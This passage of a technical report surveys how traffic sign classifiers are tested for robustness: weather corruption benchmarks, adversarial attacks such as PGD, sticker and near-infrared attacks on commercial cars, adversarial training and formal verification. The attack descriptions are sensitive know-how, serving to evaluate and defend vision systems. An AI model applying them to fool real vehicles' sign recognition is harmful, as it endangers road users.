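| All pixels changed slightly (L∞) | 53.5% | 2.1% |
| Adaptive brightness | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| One sticker | 33.8% | 27.2% |

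Both models did well on changes that resembled those in their training. The researchers had randomly cropped the training images, rotated them by up to 15 degrees and varied their colours slightly, and found that a model's robustness to a change partly reflects how well the training covered it. The 99.5% for rotation is therefore mainly evidence that this part of the training worked, and only weak evidence about robustness to changes that nobody anticipated.

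Accuracy was a poor predictor of the results in the lower half of the table. The pre-trained model was more accurate, but it failed on nearly every image when all pixels could change slightly. Its input contains 268,203 numbers, compared with 3,072 for the smaller model, so small changes may add up to a larger effect. Berghoff and colleagues attribute part of the differences to the structure of the networks and the resolution of their input, although they adjusted the tests for resolution.

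A sticker score of 27.2% means that, for about 73% of the signs, at least one of the stickers tried caused an error. If only a few positions are harmful, a randomly placed sticker would cause errors far less often than that. The result also depends on how much of the sign the sticker may cover, because a large one can make the sign unreadable to people too. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues observe in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* that earlier research concentrated on stickers designed to deceive networks and neglected the ordinary ones that vandals leave behind.

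Berghoff and colleagues also looked for patterns among the failures. For the "priority road" sign, they found groups of images with direct sunlight, very low brightness, an object in front of the sign or a background similar to the sign. These groups are more useful than the overall score for repairing a model, because engineers can collect more images of the same kind. The researchers also suggest plotting robustness across the range of each change, which would distinguish a model that fails only near 15 degrees from one that fails at 3 degrees, even if both have the same score.

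### When two changes come together

Rain often comes with dim light and a wet lens, so a car's camera images can change in several ways at once. In one test by Berghoff and colleagues, a model had a robustness score of 94.7% for shifting the image (translation) and 93.0% for scaling it. Its score for both together was 85.5%, below the 88.1% (0.947 × 0.930) expected if failures under the two changes were independent.

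The failure rates can also show whether the same weak images simply failed for different reasons, which the comparison with 88.1% leaves open. Shifting alone made 5.3% of the images fail and scaling alone 7.0%, so at most 12.3% failed under one change alone. In the combined test, 14.5% failed. If the researchers used the same ranges in all three tests, at least 2.2% of the images survived each change alone and failed only under both. On the whole GTSRB test set, that would be about 270 images that no test of a single change could have found.

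Other pairs behave differently. The score was 96.1% with rotation alone, 96.9% with blur alone and 93.5% with both, slightly above the 93.1% expected if the failures were independent. Engineers can hardly predict which pairs will interact, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The 15 corruptions in the 2019 benchmark form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three.

### Training against snow and rain

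Engineers can respond to a poor score by adding corrupted images to the training data. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this on CURE-TSR, a dataset of about 2.2 million images showing 14 types of traffic sign, with 12 kinds of disturbance at five levels. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers five times for each method.

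When trained only on clean images, the network classified 57.9% of signs correctly in the heaviest rain. Training with AugMix, a popular technique that mixes several simple image alterations, lowered this to 29.7%. In the heaviest snow, accuracy with AugMix was about 55%, also lower than with clean images alone. AugMix is meant to make models robust to corruptions in general, so engineers cannot assume that generic variety in the training data will help with a particular kind of weather.

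The better methods used a second network trained to add weather to images. The researchers drew random examples from it, kept the worst of ten, or used a gradient search to find the version most likely to cause an error. All three methods reached about 76% in the heaviest snow. In the heaviest rain, the gradient search was best with 62.8% when the training used level 5 rain, but it reached 70.2% when the training used only level 2. Training on the heaviest rain was therefore not the best preparation for it. The comparison with AugMix is somewhat unfair, because the second network was trained to produce the kind of disturbance that appeared in the test, while AugMix used no information about rain or snow.

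Even 70% is far too low for driving. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the network was tiny by current standards, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than their accuracies. The models' confidence also became less reliable as the weather grew worse.

### A larger benchmark with newer models

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, test current models on a much larger scale, using photographs from many countries. Their dataset, TS-1M, has 1,267,558 images in 454 categories, merged from existing datasets and other public sources. Altered copies enlarged the collection by roughly 30%, so the number of original images is probably just under a million. The researchers kept all copies of an image together in either the training set or the test set. This alone does not keep video frames of the same physical sign together, as GTSRB's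 split by track does.

The test covered 19 models of three types. Classic models learn from labelled images. Self-supervised models learn first from unlabelled images, for example by filling in hidden parts, and then from labelled signs. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. One of these, CLIP, compares each image with a short text for each of the 454 categories and chooses the closest match.

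Besides the overall test, there were three harder ones: across regions, on rare signs and on low-clarity images. For the test across regions, the researchers retrained each model for each of ten target datasets, leaving out the target dataset and all other images from its region except those in one worldwide collection. The rare signs belong to categories with fewer than 40 test images, which corresponds to fewer than about 180 training images. The low-clarity images are crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. The table gives the accuracy of seven of the models.

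| Model | Type | All test images | Other regions | Rare signs | Low clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Classic | 92.6% | 89.0% | 83.8% | 87.7% |
| ConvNeXt | Classic | 94.3% | 91.4% | 87.8% | 90.9% |
| MAE | Self-supervised | 91.6% | 87.6% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| SimMIM | Self-supervised | 94.0% | 90.8% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| CLIP | Vision-language | 95.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| BLIP | Vision-language | 94.5% | 90.0% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
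| LLaVA | Vision-language | 94.1% | 90.4% | 86.6% | 89.3% |

CLIP leads in every column, and its advantage is largest for rare signs, where ResNet50 makes more than twice as many errors as CLIP. The other vision-language models are much closer to ConvNeXt, so the type of model explains only part of the difference. CLIP's earlier training may also have included some of the test images or similar ones, since TS-1M draws on public sources and the researchers controlled only which images the models saw during the final training on signs.

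On GTSRB, the models trained without German images reached accuracies between 90.1% and 95.0%. The winning committee of 2011, trained on German signs, reached about 99.5%. The comparison is rough because the newer models had to choose among 454 categories instead of 43. It still suggests that the near-perfect scores on this benchmark are due in good part to training on signs from the same country.

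Vision-language models can also lose accuracy when only their text input changes, which image tests do not cover. Zhao and colleagues trained CLIP with only the names of the signs as text, and it reached 95.5% accuracy. When they added descriptions of the scene and the traffic rule for each category at test time, accuracy fell to 67.4% on the same images. After training with such descriptions, CLIP reached 95.8% and LLaVA 97.0%. A robustness requirement for such a model should therefore state which changes to the text are allowed.

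The extra accuracy can require a lot of computation. LLaVA uses about 6,200 billion calculations per image, while MobileNetV3, a classic model built for small devices, uses 0.06 billion and is only 1.4 percentage points less accurate on the full test set (92.65% against 94.06%).

TS-1M contains photographs taken in rain and fog, but the benchmark has no separate score for them. Its low-clarity test selects images by size, so it tests distant signs more than bad weather. All the scores are averages over different images, so they do not show whether a model that recognizes a particular sign in sunshine would still recognize it in rain.

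### How well simulated weather predicts real failures

Most tests simulate the weather because it is difficult to photograph the same sign in dry weather and in five levels of fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) checked whether such tests agree with results in real conditions. Their paper, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, is the largest such comparison so far for semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a category, such as road, car or traffic sign, to every pixel of a street scene. They tested many models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images, both on images with the 15 simulated corruptions at medium severity and on ACDC, a set of photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

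They calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the simulation predicts perfectly how the models compare in real conditions and 0 if it does not help at all.

| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

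The simulation accounts for 75% of the variation between models for snow, but only 12% for fog and 7% for night, as measured by the squared correlation. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions as a whole are a reliable proxy for comparing models but are unreliable for some conditions.

Even a high correlation may not show that a simulation is realistic. Simulated frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice laid over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The researchers suggest that frost and fog may disturb a network in similar ways. But good models may simply do well under most disturbances, which would produce a high correlation even if the simulation were unrealistic. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, supports this second explanation. Its models ranked almost identically under lens flare and simulated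 haze (rank correlation 0.944), although the two have different physical causes.

A correlation also shows only how the models rank, not their error rates. If every model lost 5 percentage points in simulated snow and 30 points in real snow, the correlation would be perfect. That is enough for choosing between two models, but testing a requirement that a model miss fewer than 0.5% of stop signs in rain requires measuring the actual rate.

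Fog is a good example of why simulation can go wrong. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that common benchmarks set the strength of fog with a software parameter and apply it uniformly, whereas real fog depends on distance, the shape of the scene and the light. In the standard physical model, the share of contrast that survives over a distance d is

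$$t = e^{-\beta d}$$

where β is the density of the fog. If visibility is 200 metres, β is about 0.015 per metre. A sign then keeps 74% of its contrast at 20 metres and 30% at 80 metres. A fixed fog filter gives both signs the same haze. For a cropped sign this may be acceptable, because the whole sign is about equally far away, but the engineers have to match the strength of the fog to the distance.

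Engineers can make a simulation more realistic by fitting it to photographs. *CrowdCC* measured two visual statistics that distinguish rainy images from clear ones, and two for snow, and adjusted each simulated level until it fell within the range of most real images. The paper states that this checks only appearance, not whether the models would rank the same in real weather.

*Synset Signset Germany* builds the scene in three dimensions and calculates the light, which gives better control over shadows, exposure and blur. To simulate wear, its developers trained a network on more than 200 real worn signs, but the simulation does not distinguish between dirt and damage. It also leaves out retroreflection, the property that makes signs shine in a car's headlights, so it would be a poor test of reading signs at night.

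The same project compared simulated and real images by training a network on each and testing it on the other. The network trained on simulated signs reached 98.3% on the real signs of GTSRB, close to the 99.9% reached by the network trained on GTSRB itself. But the GTSRB network reached only 89.4% on the simulated signs, and 87.4% when a different program rendered the same images. Some of the extra errors may reveal real weaknesses, because the simulated images include conditions that are missing from GTSRB. Others may come from the rendering, as the two-point difference between the programs suggests. The developers consider the images realistic enough for training, but they require considerably more realism for testing.

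Engineers can measure how far to trust a simulation for their own model. For example, they could photograph 500 signs in both clear weather and real fog, add simulated fog to the clear images, and compare the model's failures sign by sign. Suppose the model fails on 20 signs in real fog and 50 in simulated fog, with 15 signs in both groups. The simulation would reveal three quarters of the real failures, so it would be useful for finding them. But the error rate would be 10% in simulated fog and only 4% in real fog, so the engineers would still need real fog to decide whether the model meets its threshold.

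## Testing robustness to deliberate manipulation

A person who wants cars to misread a sign can look for the alteration most likely to make them do so. Engineers test for this by running the same kind of search within a stated set of changes S(x). They look for an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the model errs. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. It counts images that the model misread before the attack as failures, whereas the robustness score leaves them out. A model with 90% accuracy and 45% robust accuracy therefore has a robustness score of 45/90, or 50%.

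Testing with deliberate manipulation is useful even where nobody expects an attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails in one case in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A deliberate search is much more likely to find it.

### Projected gradient descent

Most of these tests use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that relies only on gradients. It needs a loss L, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label y a high probability and large when it does not. Starting from a random point in S(x), the search repeats the step

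$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each number in the image to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every number moves by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any number outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range.

Suppose each pixel value may change by at most 8, and each step of the search changes it by 2. A value of 120 can move between 112 and 128. If the search starts at 117 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value rises to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, then stops at the limit of 128. All the other values in the image move at the same time.

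As with simulated weather, accuracy under a given attack is only an upper limit on the model's robustness, because a stronger attack may lower it. Mądry and colleagues attacked one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network's accuracy was 56.1% against a single large step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty.

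More steps do not close the gap completely. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares PGD with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that many researchers use as a standard. The robust accuracy of eleven models trained on ImageNet was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The order of two models also reversed, with scores of 48.4% and 46.0% under PGD but 42.4% and 43.1% under AutoAttack.

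### Rules for a fair test

Engineers first have to state the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The goal may be to cause any error or a particular one, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a "white-box" attacker, who knows everything about the model, because developers cannot count on keeping a defence secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a weaker attacker as the minimum, one who knows the network's structure and training method and can query the model.

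This statement also limits what passing the test shows. BSI describes an attacker who adds mislabelled images of signs with a yellow sticky note to the training data, so that the network later misreads signs with such a note but behaves normally on all other images. A PGD search limited to slight changes in each pixel would probably not find this weakness, because a sticky note changes a few pixels a lot.

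The attack also has to suit the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences published at leading conferences. The developers of almost all of them had already tried attacks designed for their own defence, yet Tramèr and colleagues substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. They concluded that this kind of test cannot be automated. If so, a certification body needs experts who try to break each model, as well as a standard tool that makes results comparable.

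In a more recent case, the standard tool AutoAttack greatly overestimated a model's robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) studied a model that combines answers from several randomly altered copies of an image. Under AutoAttack, the model had a robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10, but the way it combined its answers distorted the gradient that guided the search. Zhang and colleagues searched on a version with a simpler combining step, averaged out the randomness and tried the resulting images on the original model. Its robust accuracy fell to 11%.

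Attacks can also contain errors. The first version of the study by Zhang and colleagues reported almost no robustness because a bug had allowed changes ten times larger than the stated limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that the changes exceeded the limit by up to twenty times. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program. Engineers can also test whether an attack is strong enough by modifying the model so that every image definitely has an adversarial example nearby, then seeing whether the attack finds it. The attack used by the defence's developers passed only 60% of these checks.

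Finally, a fair test includes several types and sizes of change. For example, Berghoff and colleagues' more accurate sign classifier resisted changes to a few pixels but not slight changes to all of them. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine types of attack in which worst-case accuracy across the attacks was below random guessing.

The permitted size of the change also affects which model looks best. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest change that fools the model on each image and plots robust accuracy against the size of the change. These curves can cross, so a model that ranks above another at a limit of 4 may rank below it at 8. On ImageNet, all ten models compared moved by at least two places in the ranking when the limit on the L∞ norm varied.

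### Adversarial training and its cost

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which uses the attack as a source of training images. With θ standing for the network's internal numbers, the goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L_\theta(x', y)\right]$$

For each training image, PGD searches for the allowed version with the highest loss (the inner maximum). Training then adjusts the network to lower the loss on these altered images (the outer minimum).

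Adversarial training usually makes models less accurate on ordinary images. The large network that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% accuracy on such images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Some small networks could not learn the harder adversarial task and gave the same answer for every image.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 published models. The average changes in the table cover only the 90 models for which he found the accuracy of the same architecture with ordinary training. The limits use a pixel scale of 0 to 255. For each set of images and limit, the last two columns describe the most robust model, which may be outside the 90.

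| Images and limit on change | Models compared | Average change in ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of most robust model | Its robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 up to about 128 | 9 | −4.0 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ up to 8 | 41 | −7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, L∞ up to 4 | 30 | −8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), L∞ up to 8 | 10 | −14.0 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |

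Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from other publications, so differences in training methods may account for part of the gap. The newest robust models in his comparison date from 2024. Training against stronger attacks does not easily improve robust models. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), a stronger training attack raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.2 points, to 50.9%, and cut ordinary accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%.

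None of these figures come from traffic signs, where the loss of accuracy could be smaller because signs are easier to tell apart. But even a fall from 99% to 95% would be serious, because a sign recogniser would make five times as many errors on ordinary signs in exchange for protection against an attack that most cars will never encounter. Carlini and colleagues note that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. They also acknowledge that resistance to small pixel changes does not imply resistance to more realistic attacks.

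### From pixels to the road

An attacker at the roadside normally has to alter the sign or the light falling on it, because they cannot edit the camera's image. The alteration has to work as the car's distance and viewing angle change. In a typical physical test, researchers put up an altered sign, film it from different distances and calculate the share of frames in which a model misses or misreads it.

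*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists attacks on sign recognition that use stickers, projected light, lasers and shadows. Many assume a white-box attacker. Later research adds patches along a sign's edge (*The Outline of Deception*, 2025) and near-infrared light (*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, 2025). People cannot see near-infrared light, so a driver or road inspector might not notice the attack.

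Most researchers have tested their attacks on academic models, which lack the rest of a car's software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four commercial car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They tested "hiding" attacks, which use stickers to stop a car from recognising a real sign. An "appearing" attack makes the car report a sign that does not exist.

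Wang and colleagues reproduced three attack methods and designed each altered sign using one of two publicly available models, because the cars' own software was secret. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, with one car counted in both groups. These five functions, three attack methods and two models gave 30 combinations. The team tested each combination three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The cars could not have relied on a map, because the signs were there only for the test.

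The cars recognised every unaltered sign. In 28 of the 30 combinations, they also recognised the altered sign in all three runs. In the other two, the attack succeeded every time, so the overall attack success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred to models other than the one used to design them.

Both successful combinations targeted the stop-sign function of the same car. One used a method whose original paper reported only 18.9% success on other models, so this function was apparently more vulnerable than many academic models. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars. A high success rate in the laboratory therefore did not reliably predict which cars, if any, an attack would affect.

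Three runs are too few to show that any single function resists an attack. By the formula for error-free tests, an attack that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate of up to 78%, at 99% confidence. The 84 failed runs together are stronger evidence that these attacks do not work on most cars, although runs with the same sign in the same light are hardly independent. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate seems too high, because it includes all sales of five brands, while the team tested one car model from each of four.

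### How memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks did so much worse on real cars. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. In what the researchers call spatial memorization, the car stores the type and position of a detected sign until it has passed that position, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

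A hiding attack on such a car must succeed at every moment when the car could recognise and store the sign. An appearing attack needs only one success. Wang and colleagues divide the distance d over which the model can detect a sign into n equal segments and measure the attack's success rate per frame, fᵢ, in each. If the car drives at speed v and needs time t to memorise a sign, it has d/(vt) chances to do so. The estimated success rates for the whole system are

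$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_i^{\text{hide}}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - f_i^{\text{appear}}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

A car driving at 40 km/h that needs 0.27 seconds to memorise a sign has about ten chances to do so within 30 metres. If a hiding attack has an independent 90% chance of success each time, the sign stays hidden all ten times with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A false sign with an independent 10% chance of appearing each time appears at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

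The table shows the first formula applied to white-box hiding attacks on stop signs. Wang and colleagues filmed these attacks outdoors and tested them on academic models. They averaged the system estimates over several speeds and memorisation times.

| Attack method | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a system with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
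| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Under the metric, a hiding attack fails if the car recognises the sign at any point before passing it. RP2 succeeded in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car would probably recognise the sign. That may be too late to stop, because a car travelling at 35 mph (56 km/h) and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 17 metres, even if it reacts instantly. The metric is therefore reasonable for a dashboard display but underestimates the danger for a car that drives itself.

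The formulas also multiply the probabilities as if the moments were independent. An altered sign that fools the model at one moment will probably fool it at the next, so a real hiding attack may succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where each attack in the example either works at all ten moments or fails at all ten, the hiding attack succeeds 90% of the time and the false sign appears only 10% of the time.

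Memory also cannot explain all the results from the cars. The only car the researchers fooled had memory, and the one car without it resisted all six attacks they tried on it. Differences between the cars' perception models must also matter, but outsiders cannot examine them.

### Model or whole system

These results favour setting the safety requirement for the whole system. A requirement on the model alone would treat a missed frame and a false detection in one frame as similar errors, although the system's memory may correct the first and preserve the second. It would also leave out some attacks. BSI mentions attackers who project a sign onto a building or show one on an electronic billboard. A model that reads such a picture as a speed limit has classified the image correctly, so the system needs context, such as the sign's position, to reject it. Three of the four cars that Wang and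 colleagues tested stored a sign after it was displayed for just one second.

Tests of the model are still necessary, because tests of whole cars are slow and give little insight into causes. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for three runs with each sign, and estimate that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. When testing a model, engineers can attack thousands of images and use the model's gradients. They must therefore translate the system requirement into limits for the model.

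Suppose, for illustration, that an attack may succeed against the whole system in at most 1% of cases and that the car has ten chances to memorise a sign. The table shows the highest attack success rate that engineers could accept at each chance.

| Attack | Ten independent moments | Moments that all succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real sign | 63% | 1% |
| Making a false sign appear | 0.1% | 1% |

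Engineers who do not know how strongly the moments depend on each other should use the stricter limit in each row. The limit for false signs is then ten times stricter than the limit for hidden ones. The 63% limit would be acceptable only with evidence that the moments are independent. For a self-driving car, only the moments when the car still has enough distance to stop should count.

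## Proving robustness mathematically

A proof covers all the allowed changes to an image, most of which even a thorough search for errors leaves untested. Verification tools treat the trained network as a formula and calculate limits on its outputs for the whole set S(x) of allowed changes at once. If those limits show that the correct class scores highest throughout the set, the tool has produced a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change in the set alters the predicted class.

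ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), describes how to use formal methods. According to its introduction, statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes formal analysis. The analysis ends with a proof, a counterexample (an allowed change that causes an error) or no result.

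### Four properties to prove

The standard defines four properties over a domain, a set of possible inputs described by measurable attributes. The traffic sign examples and their numbers are invented.

| Property | Criterion | Traffic sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The output stays the same for every input in the domain | The model reads "stop" in every version of an image that is up to 10% brighter or darker |
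| Sensitivity | The output varies by no more than a stated threshold over the domain | The estimated position of the sign moves by less than 0.5 metres under the same changes |
| Relevance | The influence of the inputs on the output follows an expected order | Pixels on the sign influence the answer more than pixels in the background |
| Reachability | From stated starting conditions, the system cannot reach a failure state | A car 80 metres before a stop sign, at no more than 50 km/h, never enters the junction without stopping |

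Stability suits classifiers, and sensitivity suits models that output a number. Relevance is more open to dispute, because two networks can rank the pixels differently and both be acceptable. ISO/IEC therefore recommends agreeing on a way to resolve conflicting results, such as a vote. Reachability comes closest to what a safety engineer wants to know, but proving it also requires a model of the car and the road, and the proof holds only as far as that model is accurate.

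Most proofs are local, meaning they cover changes to one test image but not other photographs of the same object. A global proof would cover every possible input. This is feasible for an aircraft collision avoidance network, whose few inputs have a clear meaning, but nobody can specify the set of all images of stop signs. Engineers therefore prove robustness for one image at a time and report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a proof of robustness. This share is estimated from a sample, so it needs a binomial confidence bound.

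### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value each unit of the network can take, layer by layer. Imagine a tiny network that distinguishes stop signs from speed limits using two numbers, the brightness x₁ of the sign's rim and x₂ of its centre. Both are relative to the average brightness of the frame, so they can be negative. The network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and its output m is the score for "stop" minus the score for "speed limit":

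$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2$$

For an image with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so the answer is "stop". Now let each input change by up to 0.1:

- x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
- h₁ therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4.
- m is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

Since m stays positive, the answer is "stop" for every allowed change, and the proof is complete. If each input may change by up to 0.25, the same steps give a different result:

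- x₁ lies between 0.35 and 0.85, and x₂ between 0.15 and 0.65.
- h₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.3 and 0.7, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.7.
- m is at least 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2.

This case is undecided because the lower bound can be negative even if m never is. The calculation combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.35, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.85, and no image has both values. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the intervals can soon become too wide to prove anything.

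### Tighter bounds and branch and bound

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. When the inputs may change by 0.25, the sum x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. The unit h₂ has a bend where x₁ − x₂ crosses zero, and the method replaces it with a straight line that lies on or above it over the whole range:

$$h_2 \le 0.7\,(x_1 - x_2) + 0.21$$

Substituting both into the formula for m gives

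$$m \ge 0.3\,x_1 + 1.7\,x_2 - 0.21 \ge 0.3 \cdot 0.35 + 1.7 \cdot 0.15 - 0.21 = 0.15$$

This proves the case that could not be decided with intervals. But for changes of up to 0.35, the straight line is also too loose, giving a lower bound on m of −0.15. Branch and bound then splits the problem at the bend, where x₁ = x₂. If x₁ is at least x₂, then m = 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₂ is zero and m = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.3. Since m is positive in both branches, the answer is "stop" for all changes of up to 0.35.

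| Allowed change per input | Lower bound from intervals | Lower bound from straight line | Lower bound after splitting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Proved by intervals |
| 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Proved by straight line |
| 0.35 | −0.60 | −0.15 | 0.10 | Proved by splitting |
| 0.45 | −1.00 | −0.45 | −0.10 | Counterexample at x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = −0.05 |

A verification method is sound if it never declares a property proved when a counterexample exists. It is complete if it always reaches a yes or no, given enough time. Methods that use interval or straight-line bounds are sound but incomplete. Branch and bound is sound and complete for networks built from units like h₁ and h₂, but each split can double the number of cases. With 50 undecided units there could be 2⁵⁰ cases, about a thousand trillion, so in practice the method may take too long to reach an answer.

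Results from VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verification tools, show the benefit of splitting. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised straight-line bounds with branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, attacks the network with projected gradient descent and then tries straight-line bounds without splitting. On 200 cases with networks for CIFAR-100, both tools found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also produced 127 proofs, while SuperSimple produced none. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which simple bounds can prove robustness, which exaggerates the difference.

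A tool can also give wrong answers even if its method is sound on paper. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The contest can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so some false proofs may have gone undetected. Rounding also causes problems: *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports counterexamples that made a network fail on one computer but not on another. The organisers' long-term goal is to require every tool to output its proof. A much simpler program could then check the proof, which would be valuable in a safety case.

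### Randomized smoothing

Branch and bound must analyse a network's internals, which becomes harder as networks grow, whereas randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs. Engineers make many copies of an image, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and classify each copy with the network. The majority vote is the output of a new, smoothed model.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how far an image can change before this vote can change. Let p be a lower confidence bound on the probability that the network answers "stop" for a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the smoothed model answers "stop" for every image within the L2 distance

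$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In the worst case, all the images that the network reads as "stop" lie on one side of a flat boundary. Moving the original image a distance r straight towards this boundary lowers the probability of a "stop" vote from p to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as r is smaller than R.

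With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. To establish p = 0.99 at 99% confidence, engineers first choose the class "stop" using one set of noisy copies, then need 459 new copies that are all classified as "stop". Adding copies increases the radius slowly, and even 100,000 copies all classified as "stop" would raise it to just 0.98.

On the scale of 0 to 255, a radius of 0.58 is about 148. Making a whole 32-by-32-pixel image brighter by 8 is a change of 443, about three times that radius. The certificate therefore covers small disturbances but not the brightness changes that occur in everyday driving.

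The certificate also holds only at the stated confidence. Among 1,000 certificates at 99% confidence, engineers have to allow for about ten false ones. The certificate applies to the smoothed model, so the car has to run that model. At 25 frames per second, 459 copies per frame require more than 11,000 classifications per second for a single sign. Using 50 copies would be faster, but near the edge of the radius the votes can be almost evenly split, and a small sample could give either answer.

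The noise is strong, with a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels out of 255, so engineers usually have to train the network on noisy images. But the method works with large networks. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, for changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.5.

### Certificates for brightness, rotation and blur

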